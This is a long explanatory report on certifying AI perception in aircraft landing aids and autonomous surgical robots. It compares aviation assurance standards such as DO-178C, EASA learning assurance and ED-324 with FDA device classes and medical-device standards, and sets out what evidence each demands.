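# Certifying AI Perception in Aircraft and Surgical Robots: The Evidence Required and the Evidence Available

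## What AI perception does in aircraft and surgery, and what certifying it means

AI perception uses learned models, mostly neural networks, to turn camera images or other sensor data into facts that a machine can act on, such as where the runway is or which strand of tissue is the bile duct. Engineers are building these models for aircraft and surgical robots, and in both fields a product needs official approval before it enters service. In aviation, this approval is called certification. For medical devices, the legal terms are clearance, authorisation or approval in the United States and conformity assessment in the European Union. Both systems developed around machines whose behaviour engineers specified in advance, but a perception model learns its behaviour from examples.

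An aircraft landing aid, for example, finds the corners of a runway in a camera image and uses them to compute the aircraft's position. During gallbladder removal, a surgical robot has to identify the cystic duct and cystic artery among everything around them, then clip them.

### From camera to runway

An airliner on approach usually gets its position from satellite navigation or from the instrument landing system, a set of radio beams transmitted from beside the runway. Vision-based landing is meant as a backup for when those signals are degraded or missing, according to *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes it in its list of concrete uses of AI in aviation, which Waller sets out in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

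The processing has three stages in the design that Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, adopt for their public collection of runway images. A first network draws a box around the runway, and software crops the image to that box. A second network marks the key points, typically the four corners. The last stage can be ordinary geometry with no learning in it. Each corner has known coordinates on the ground, so the computer searches for the one camera position and orientation from which the corners would appear where the network marked them. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, write the problem as

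$$\arg\min_{p,R}\ \sum_{i} \left\| y_i - \text{project}(\xi_i;\, p, R) \right\|^2$$

where ξᵢ is the true location of corner i, yᵢ is the pixel where the network put it, and p and R are the aircraft's position and orientation.

Errors in one stage of this chain can affect the next. A box that cuts off part of the runway can leave a corner out of the second network's input, and a box that is too loose reduces the detail in that input. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes this trade-off. When the first network proposes several runways, the pipeline in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* keeps the one with the highest confidence score. If the parallel runway scored highest, its detection would therefore pass through to the geometry stage.

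Small errors in the image can also cause large errors in the aircraft's estimated position. With the camera settings of LARD 2.0 (1,024 pixels across a 60° field of view), a runway 45 m wide is only 6.7 pixels wide from 6,000 m away. If a computer judged distance from that width alone, overestimating it by one pixel would put the aircraft almost 800 m closer than it is. Using the runway's four corners gives the calculation more information, but Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, warn that corner errors above two pixels can mean position errors of hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight.

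These errors can cause harm only when something steers by them. Suppose the autopilot takes its height from an altimeter and its distance from the camera, and the camera's estimate is 300 m too short. On a normal 3° descent, the aircraft should be about 16 m lower at the estimated distance, so the autopilot descends. The danger depends on how far the aircraft is from the runway. LARD 2.0 covers the approach from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold. At an assumed speed of 70 m/s (136 knots), the aircraft is 86 seconds from the threshold at the start of this range and 4 seconds from it at the end, and its height falls from about 330 m to about 31 m. A 16 m deviation is small at the start, when there is more than a minute for later images or an alert pilot to correct it, but it is about half the remaining height at the end.

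Near the threshold, the runway is about 140 pixels wide, so a one-pixel error would not cause an error that large, but other problems could. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) notes that a solver that relies only on the runway's corners can fail entirely when they leave the frame or are hidden on final approach. The geometry also becomes more sensitive to small errors at low altitude. The pilot can climb away and try again, but this works only if a person or system detects the problem in time.

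### From endoscope to clip

Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year, most of them by laparoscopy, using a camera and long instruments passed through small cuts. The gallbladder drains through the cystic duct and gets its blood from the cystic artery. The surgeon clears the fat away from both, closes them with clips (three on each in the robot experiments below) and cuts between the clips. The danger is that the surgeon can mistake the common bile duct, the main drain from the liver to the gut, for the nearby cystic duct.

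Major bile duct injury happens in roughly 0.15–0.36% of these operations, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, and can lead to sepsis, repeated surgery and early death. The same review cites an analysis of 252 injuries that traced 97% of them to a visual illusion and only a few to poor technique. According to *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury*, the surgeons in that analysis tended to keep their first reading of the anatomy even after noticing something odd. So most of the harm already comes from human errors of perception. The standard precaution is the "critical view of safety", a dissection that exposes both structures clearly enough to identify them before cutting. *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety (CVS)* reports that surgeons cannot achieve it in around 10% of cases.

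Researchers have built the robotic version in two different ways. The system in *Point Cloud Segmentation for Autonomous Clip Positioning in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Gyenes, Franke and colleagues, 2026) has an explicit perception stage. A 3D camera produces a cloud of points, a network labels the points that belong to the duct and the artery, and software fits a smooth curve through each and picks three clip positions along it. A human operator approves every planned motion and closes the clip by hand. The duct is 5 mm across and the clip 6.5 mm wide, which leaves 0.75 mm on either side. On six artificial gallbladders with silicone vessels, the robot placed all 36 clips correctly. During these trials, the operator rejected five suspect labellings and had the system try again.

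The system in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) consists of two networks and produces no such map of the anatomy for anyone to inspect. Every three seconds, the upper network takes the five latest endoscope frames and outputs an instruction in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, or a correction. The lower network turns the instruction and the current images into about two seconds of robot motion, according to the summary in *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. The system clipped and cut both vessels in all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, with no human intervention beyond loading clips and changing tools.

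*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training data, says the "left tube" is "typically the cystic duct". People had dissected each specimen until two separate tubes were in plain view, and they left out about 10% of specimens because of abnormal anatomy. The set-up in the experiment by Gyenes and colleagues also represents the moment after the surgeon has identified both structures. Both robots showed that they can locate a tube precisely, but neither experiment tested whether the robot can decide if the tube is the right one, which is the judgement that goes wrong in most injuries caused by human surgeons.

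A surgical robot can stop and wait in a way that an aircraft cannot, so the supervisor can allow as much time as they want for correction before a cut, though none remains afterwards. Axel Krieger, who led the work on SRT-H, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran the robot slowly so that people could step in. In the ImitateCholec recordings, a single step, such as placing one clip, takes about four seconds on average. At that pace, SRT-H's upper network would run only once or twice per step, but that can be enough to correct an error. In one video on the project page, Johns Hopkins' *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once before the upper network redirects it to one.

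Krieger named live pigs as the next step, and another group has since tested a learned policy for appendectomy in live animals, in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026). Hospital robots are far less autonomous. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reports that 86% of the 49 surgical robots US regulators cleared between 2015 and 2023 are at the lowest level of assistance.

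### How a network learns the task

A neural network is a very long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. To train a corner-finder, engineers collect images xᵢ together with the correct corner positions yᵢ, the labels. They run the images through the network and measure how far off its answers are. In the simplest version the measure, or loss, is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| f_w(x_i) - y_i \right\|^2$$

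where f_w is the network with weights w and N is the number of images. Software then works out in which direction to nudge each weight so that L shrinks, nudges them all slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. SRT-H learned by imitation, which is the same procedure with a different kind of label: the motion a person made when the cameras showed that scene. Its training set held some 18,000 such demonstrations.

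The labels matter as much as the images. Bougacha and colleagues generated about 110,000 images from flight simulators and satellite maps, where the virtual camera's exact position is known. But the runway corners in the public database they started from were typically off by a few metres, and they had to correct them separately for each image source. A network trained on the uncorrected corners would have learned to mark the wrong spots, and a test using the same labels would have scored those spots as correct.

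Testing means running the finished network on data not used in training, to find out whether it generalises. LARD 2.0 assigns whole airports to either training or testing, about half to each, because a network could otherwise do well on the test by memorising the surroundings of a particular runway.

In conventional avionics software, an engineer can trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves, and reviewers can check the code against that requirement. A neural network has no comparable code to trace, because no one writes down what a runway corner looks like. The requirement for the clipping robot is easy to state (find the target to within 0.75 mm), but whether the network meets it depends on details of the training data that the requirement does not mention. Gyenes and colleagues found that their success rate fell from 94.9% to 4.9% when they stopped adding random jitter to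 the training points, and to 7.6% when they left out the synthetic scans used before the 60 real ones.

Good test results are not conclusive either. A network may have learned to rely on something that merely appears alongside runways in the data, such as a colour cast or a type of haze, and a test set with the same pattern will not expose the problem. Valentin and colleagues make this argument in their 2026 paper and note that the existing standard for airborne software already holds that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. Their 2025 paper adds that a network can assign high confidence to badly wrong outputs on images unlike those it was trained on.

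Engineers therefore have to state the conditions in which a model is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). For LARD 2.0, the ODD includes the distance range already given, a sideways deviation of at most 3° from the runway's centreline, a descent angle between 1.8° and 5.2°, limits on pitch, roll and yaw, runways with standard threshold markings, and good weather. The weather limit exists partly because some of the image sources cannot render night or storms, which are conditions in which an airline would want the backup. A surgical ODD would have to cover the state of the tissue, which in SRT-H's training data is two separable tubes that have already been dissected. That ODD would exclude patients in whom surgeons cannot obtain the critical view, who are among the hardest cases.

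### A score, a guarantee and a certificate

People use the word "certified" loosely in this field, and three different things hide behind it.

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed test set. The 94.9% above comes from 72 labelled scans of six artificial gallbladders. During the live runs, the same system had a success rate of at least 87.8%, counting every labelling the operator rejected as a failure. Both figures are correct, but neither predicts how well the system would perform on a patient.

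A guarantee is a bounded claim that holds under stated conditions. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) uses the geometry of a camera to design a network whose position error has a provable upper limit. Such a limit is a stronger kind of claim than any average, but it depends on the accuracy of the camera model. "Certified" in the title means mathematically bounded, and no aviation authority was involved.

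Certification is an authority's decision about a whole product in a stated use. It covers the camera, the computer, the networks, the geometry, and what the pilot or surgeon should do when something goes wrong. The same corner-finder might be acceptable as a cross-check on a working radio beam but not as the only guidance for an autopilot flying through cloud. The clipping robot could not reach that decision, whatever its score, because its 3D camera is too big for clinical use and the smaller one its builders tried was not accurate enough.

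Aviation and medical regulators both accept some risk that a product will fail. In aviation, the worse a failure's effects, the less probable it must be, with a limit of one in a billion flight hours for catastrophic failures. Medical regulators weigh the expected benefit to patients against the residual risk, which is the risk left after the maker has done what it can to reduce it.

The medical test depends heavily on the comparison used. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports injury rates of 0.72% when surgeons operated through a robot and 0.23% when they held the instruments themselves. *Robotic Cholecystectomy* reviews later studies of experienced robotic surgeons, in which the rate of major injuries was 0.1% or lower. An autonomous robot that injured the duct in 0.2% of patients would look safer than the robotic surgery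 in the first paper but at least twice as dangerous as the experienced surgeons in the later studies.

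## What aviation rules require

When an aircraft maker applies for certification, its engineers start by listing the ways each function on the aircraft could fail, including by continuing to run but giving false information. They grade each outcome by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. Under the rules, each graded outcome is a failure condition.

The grade depends on how the aircraft uses the function. If a camera-based landing aid stops working while the pilot can see the runway and has a good radio beam, the crew has slightly more to do, so the failure is minor. If the same aid feeds a wrong position to an autopilot landing in fog and nobody notices, the aircraft may crash, so the failure is catastrophic.

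### Probability limits and assurance levels

Each grade comes with a limit on how often the failure condition may occur. It also comes with a development assurance level (DAL), from A to E, which sets how rigorous the development has to be. These are the usual values for large aeroplanes:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | A |
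| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious injury or death of a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from old accident statistics. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions. That leaves each one with

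$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

Small aeroplanes get looser limits, down to one in a million for the simplest single-engine types.

No test programme could fly enough hours to observe a one-in-a-billion rate, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft carries two that work independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The standard ARP4761 describes how to do these calculations. Its companion, ARP4754, covers the development of aircraft systems as a whole, including which assurance level each part gets. The rules for large aeroplanes also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

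This arithmetic does not work for software. Two computers running the same program share its bugs, so an input that triggers a bug makes both fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, therefore gives software no failure rate, and a maker cannot claim that level A software fails once in a billion hours. Higher levels instead require a stricter process, with 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. DO-254 takes a similar approach to complex electronic hardware.

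The process depends on being able to trace each requirement to the code. For example, a requirement might be to begin the flare, the nose-up manoeuvre just before touchdown, when the height is below 50 feet and the altimeter reading is valid. Engineers break this into more detailed requirements, write the code, and record which lines implement each requirement. Testers write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests ran, which is called structural coverage.

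At level C, the tests have to run every statement. At level B, they also have to take every branch both ways. At level A, they also have to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For the flare rule, that takes one test with both conditions true and two more with each condition false in turn. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the program does something nobody asked for.

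### Where a trained network breaks the chain

In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on machine learning. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), is a "statement of concerns" that compares existing standards with how engineers develop learned models. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the committee concluded the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. EASA and its American counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), have endorsed the concerns.

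Engineers can require a network to mark each runway corner to within two pixels, but they cannot break this down into detailed requirements for individual weights. The training images and their labels serve as those requirements instead, so a wrong label is effectively a wrong requirement. There may be thousands of labels that nobody has read individually.

Traceability is the next requirement to fail. The committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), attributes this to a machine producing the network's detailed design.

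Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but the figure means very little. The code of a typical network is a short set of loops that multiply, add and pass the result to the next layer. Every image runs through all of this code, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A test using one plain grey image would therefore get the same score as a test using 10,000 photographs of runways.

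This also removes the main defence against unintended behaviour. In ordinary code, an unwanted function usually has its own lines, which coverage can expose. But a network's reliance on haze would be spread across the same weights as everything useful it has learned.

Moving the network to the aircraft can also change its output. Engineers train the network on powerful computers with tools that may be unsuitable for avionics, then convert it to run on a much smaller machine, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. The conversion could slightly shift the corners the network marks, and a shift of a few pixels can matter for a landing aid. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers have to check for this after integrating the software and the chip, because examining either one separately would not reveal it.

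A network with bug-free code and working hardware will still misread some images. These errors occur at some rate, as hardware failures do, but they also cluster around particular inputs, as software faults do. Two copies of the network, each with its own camera, would probably both misread the same misleading scene, so multiplying their error rates would not give the chance that both are wrong. The existing standards have one method for random failures and another for design errors, and neither quite fits a misread image.

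The committee proposes to treat the deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, with safety defined through performance thresholds and acceptable error. Someone must still choose the thresholds and show that the model meets them in conditions for which no images exist. DO-178C and DO-254 would continue to apply to the code and the chip, but a developer could meet all their objectives and still have a network that mistakes a taxiway for a runway.

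### Learning assurance

EASA responded by extending assurance to the data and the training. In a 2021 paper quoted in Aviation Today (2021), the agency argued that the main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on a sample would perform adequately on unseen operational data. It called the new approach learning assurance, formally defined as all the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The model must also generalise, be robust and meet its requirements at a specified level of performance.

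EASA published the current version of the method in March 2024 as the 283-page Concept Paper Issue 02. It is not a binding rule, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. Its worked examples include a visual landing system that EASA studied with the company Daedalean, and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing.

Conventional development follows a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. For a landing aid, the steps would run roughly as follows:

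1. **Requirements.** Engineers write requirements for the "machine-learning constituent", which is the network plus the software that prepares its input and processes its output. They also define the operational design domain (ODD).
2. **Data.** They define what counts as good data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and verify the training, validation and test sets against that definition. This is the stage at which someone should notice runway corners that are a few metres off.
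3. **Training and verification.** They choose performance measures, train the network and test it on independent data that reflects real operations. They also test its robustness to noise, small disturbances and abnormal situations.
4. **Implementation.** They freeze the model, convert it for the aircraft's computer, and show that the conversion did not degrade its behaviour.
5. **Integration.** They verify the complete system against the original requirements. If the maker later changes the computer, it has to work out which objectives to meet again, because the earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

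The most demanding objective in the third step is probably LM-04, which requires quantifiable generalisation bounds. Unlike a test score, such a bound sets a limit on how much worse the model can be expected to do on new images from the same ODD. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to produce the bound by combining large, varied tests with theoretical analysis.

Explainability serves two groups. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need enough technical detail to work out why a model behaved as it did, perhaps with a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced the output. Pilots need far less information, but it should be relevant and arrive at the right moment. EASA also asks for data recording, so that the maker can monitor the system in use and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

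The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule than EASA's. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that "black box" systems are unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Applied literally, this would exclude most deep vision networks. Where full insight into a model's logic is not achievable, EASA instead expects additional safety measures to deal with the remaining risk. This is more workable, but it leaves monitors, backups and crews to handle much of that risk.

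EASA also does not specify the tools or processes developers should use to meet its objectives, as Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*. The agency commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete methods, and has published the final report by the three contractors, Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and Numalis. The project examined generalisation, robustness, and whether data are complete and representative. Later work has proposed several measures of coverage for the last of these.

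### The level C ceiling

EASA classifies AI systems on two separate scales. The AI level, from 0 to 3, describes how much authority the system has. A landing aid that only draws a box around the runway for the pilot would be Level 1, assistance. If it steered the aircraft while a pilot supervised and could override it, it would be Level 2. With little or no human intervention in real time, it would be Level 3. The assurance level, from A (most severe) to E, describes how bad a failure would be. Issue 02 covers AI Levels 1 and 2, but not assurance levels A and B.

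Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only applications in which the machine-learning constituents contain no individual software or hardware items at assurance level A or B. EASA also restricts these first applications to offline supervised learning, in which engineers train the model on labelled examples before it goes into service. A runway detector already learns that way, so the limit on assurance level is the restriction that matters for it.

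A network limited to level C may still be usable in a more critical function, as long as it is not the only protection against a crash. For a catastrophic failure condition, ARP4754 lets a designer keep one part at level A and assign level C to another part that is sufficiently independent of it. A learned runway detector could then cross-check a conventional level A guidance channel. But EASA allows no reduction merely because the network is one component of a larger system, so the designer would have to show that the conventional channel is independent of the network and can prevent the accident without it.

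The industry standard has the same upper limit. After its statement of concerns, the SAE and EUROCAE committee began writing a full standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. The August 2025 draft covered only supervised models that do not adapt in service, and only up to level C. If the hazard assessment calls for a higher level, developers cannot use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The draft also leaves out human factors and information security.

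The standard is late as well. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments to resolve, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In December 2026, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The accompanying reports, including one with worked use cases and another on reinforcement learning, have a target date of June 2027. Developers may therefore have to wait until then for examples of how to apply the standard.

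EASA is turning its guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The proposal sets general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in Level 1 and Level 2 systems. EASA told Halldale that it limits the criticality of AI systems at first and does not permit them to keep learning during operation. Updates must go through offline training and a documented change process.

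EASA has not yet attached these specifications to the rules for particular kinds of aircraft and operation. It planned to publish a second proposal that would do this in 2026, according to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025). That proposal had not appeared by September 2026, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the comment period on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. For now, EASA handles applications one at a time through special conditions, which are extra requirements it writes for a particular project.

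The first of these projects are fairly modest. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected a runway-overrun alerting system to be certified first, followed by one that detects other aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, thought a traffic detector could be certified in early 2026. An overrun alert is much easier to certify than landing guidance because it only warns the crew, who still fly the aircraft.

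EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. The consultation ended on 12 August, and EASA still listed the document as a proposal on 5 December. Neither EASA's June announcement (EASA, 2026) nor the paper it presented to Asia-Pacific regulators in September (EASA, 2026) mentions lifting the exclusion of levels A and B. The exclusion probably still applies, although neither document confirms it.

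Issue 03 may make the ceiling more flexible in one respect. According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), it introduces a "net safety benefit", under which EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. A system whose failure would be hazardous, normally requiring level B, might then qualify at level C. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. Aviation regulators have traditionally assessed what happens when a system fails without giving credit for the accidents it prevents, so this change would bring them closer to the way medical regulators weigh benefit against risk. However, the post is a secondary account of a draft, and the final text may differ.

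### The American approach

The FAA wants to learn from individual projects rather than write a framework first. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from existing rules, which already require any system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. The FAA plans to introduce new methods only where the old ones prove inadequate, and to start with low-risk applications.

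The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is fixed when it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in operation. The designer of a learned system controls exactly which version flies, whereas a learning system in service may come to differ from the version the FAA examined. The FAA wants separate assurance methods for the two, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expect its initial approvals to cover only learned systems. In practice, that restriction matches EASA's position.

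In the roadmap, the FAA also insists that AI is a tool and can never be responsible for anything. It reasons that when automation takes over a task from a pilot, responsibility for that task moves to the designer, and that calling AI a "copilot" obscures this. The term could also lead pilots to expect a system to fail in the ways a person does.

A Collins Aerospace project shows how the American method works. The company developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is level D. Collins described the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results to the FAA. The two agreed on a way to show compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. The network was a small part of a larger program, but that did not loosen the requirements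 it had to meet. This account comes partly from Collins, since Cofer works there.

The Collins case is a precedent, but it may not help vision systems much. Collins had a conventional algorithm that could calculate the right answer for any number of test inputs. Nobody has an algorithm that finds the runway correctly in every possible image, which is why engineers want a neural network.

Since the roadmap, the FAA has explained its expectations in technical meetings with industry. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and provide evidence for each:

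- how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the development data
- how it behaves both inside and outside its ODD
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the development data cover the whole range of valid inputs

These expectations explain the FAA's main reservation about ED-324, that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the model that will actually fly. The objection has some force. Process evidence for ordinary software is persuasive partly because reviewers can also read the code to see whether the process worked, but they have much less to check with a neural network. However, no practical amount of testing on the finished model can demonstrate the very low failure rates that aviation demands. A convincing case will probably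 need both kinds of evidence, and neither regulator has yet said how much of each would be enough at levels A and B.

A maker that sells in both markets could also face two separate reviews. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicate certification work could make the technology uneconomic, and they recommend joint pilot projects and a shared standard. ED-324 is the obvious candidate for that standard, but EASA has conditions for recognising it, including that it should also cover air traffic management and draw on experience from real certification projects.

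Guidance for spacecraft is looser. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes the standards for European space projects, has a machine-learning handbook, but ECSS handbooks only offer advice, while its standards contain requirements that a customer can put into a contract. Satellites also have no equivalent of an airliner's type certificate. The customer, often a space agency, decides whether the evidence is good enough, and it can choose to risk an uncrewed mission on a vision system that no aviation authority would accept for passengers.

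## What medical-device rules require of surgical robots

Medical-device rules start from the intended use, which is the maker's written statement of what the device does and for which patients, whereas aviation rules start from the ways a function can fail. The intended use and its risks determine the device's class, and the class determines how much evidence the maker has to provide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three classes, from class I for low-risk devices such as hand-held retractors to class III for the highest risks. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 49 surgical robots the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 and reported that it treats all surgical robots as class II.

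### The American routes to market

Forty-four of those 49 robots reached the market through a premarket notification, usually called a 510(k). The maker picks a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ if the new device is as safe and effective and the differences raise no new kind of safety question. Most of the evidence comes from bench and software tests. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical data.

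The other five robots had no suitable predicate and took the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA assesses the risks and benefits of these devices directly. If it agrees to put a device in class II, it writes "special controls", requirements that every later device of that type must meet. The device can then serve as a predicate for others. CMR Surgical's Versius, a robot that surgeons use for gallbladder removal, came to market this way, according to Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*.

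Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA). The maker cannot rely on a predicate and has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, which normally takes clinical trials. Guzman and colleagues call this route rare for AI surgical tools and give one example, an imaging system used during breast surgery to check for cancer left at the edges of tissue. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, cite an industry survey that estimated the average cost of bringing a device to market at $31 million through a 510(k) and $94 million through PMA. The survey is old, but a gap that large gives makers a strong reason to keep their devices in class II.

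In an August 2026 talk to military medical researchers, an official in the FDA office that reviews surgical devices warned that adding autonomy may change a device's classification, so that "what was a Class II device may require PMA" (Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*).

A device with no adequate predicate falls into class III automatically, but its maker can seek a lower class through a De Novo request if special controls can manage the risk. Since 2015, the FDA has used the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to stress that the surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments. A robot that decides for itself which tube to clip raises the new question of whether it can pick the right one, so its maker would probably struggle to find an adequate predicate.

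Agler also listed new risks of autonomy. The machine may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it, it may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy, and users may defer to it when it is wrong. Suggested ways to reduce these risks include bench tests, algorithm validation, human factors testing, and animal and clinical studies. For a robot that cuts ducts, the first risk is the hardest to reduce because nobody can undo the cut.

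More autonomy does not always put a robot in a higher device class. The FDA used an ordinary 510(k) to clear a robot that mills bone on its own, following a plan the surgeon has approved.

### Levels of autonomy

Yang and colleagues proposed a scale of six levels for medical robots in 2017. Lee and colleagues adapted it to surgery and used it to sort the 49 robots:

| Level | Who does what | Robots cleared |
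|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon operates without a robot | Not counted |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement, and the robot steadies or guides it | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot carries out a preprogrammed task that the surgeon has chosen and set up | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for this patient, the surgeon picks or edits one, and the robot carries it out | 3 |
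| 4, high autonomy | The robot picks the plan, and the surgeon approves it and supervises | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot handles the whole procedure and needs no surgeon | 0 |

The FDA has authorised a few more robots since then. In December 2026, RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* put the total at more than 50.

Researchers do not apply the levels consistently. Yang and colleagues put robots that copy the surgeon's hand movements at level 0, while Lee and colleagues put them at level 1. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at level 4, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 3. SRT-H, the robot that clipped and cut the vessels of pig gallbladders, is hard to classify because it chose and corrected its own actions without asking for approval, as a level 4 robot would, but performed only one part of an operation.

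The levels also don't measure risk, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. One of their three level 3 robots harvests hair follicles for transplants. It has more autonomy than a level 1 robot used by a heart surgeon, but its mistakes matter much less. The second mills bone for joint replacements, the third positions needles for prostate biopsies, and none of the three has to distinguish the cystic duct from the common bile duct.

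Yang and colleagues saw a further legal problem at level 5 and possibly level 4, because a robot that makes medical decisions is arguably practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. They suggested that the FDA could certify the robot's design while the medical profession licensed the robot to operate, as it licenses human surgeons.

### What the standards require of perception

Makers also rely on technical standards, and regulators accept conformity with them as part of the evidence. Five documents matter most for a surgical robot.

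ISO 14971 covers risk management. The maker lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, reduces the risk, and judges whether what remains is acceptable. A common way to estimate the likelihood is to multiply the probability of a hazardous situation (P₁) by the probability that it leads to harm (P₂). Suppose a network mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct in 1 operation in 100, the supervising surgeon misses 1 in 10 of those errors, and half of the missed errors injure the patient. Then

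$$P_1 \times P_2 = (0.01 \times 0.1) \times 0.5 = 0.0005$$

or one injury in 2,000 operations. These numbers are invented, and ISO 14971 has no method for finding the real ones for a learned model. It also leaves the maker to decide what level of risk is acceptable. A separate guidance document, AAMI TIR34971, applies the process to machine learning and covers problems such as biased data, but it does not set error limits.

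IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle. The maker must assume that the software will fail, and assign it to class A, B or C according to the worst injury it could contribute to. A duct finder that steers a clip applier would be class C, the strictest, unless something outside the software reliably prevented the injury. Class C software needs documented requirements, a detailed design for each unit, and tests at every stage. These requirements resemble those of aviation's DO-178C, although IEC 62304 does not require structural coverage. Both standards deal with conventional code and do not cover training data or labels.

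IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, requires the maker to identify the device's "essential performance", meaning any function whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. The device must also stay safe when any single part fails. Moon Surgical's Maestro, a robot that holds the camera and instruments in keyhole surgery, has duplicate position sensors, limits on speed and torque, and brakes that engage if the power fails. These protect well against broken parts, but a network can misread an image without any part failing, so the single-fault test may not catch the error.

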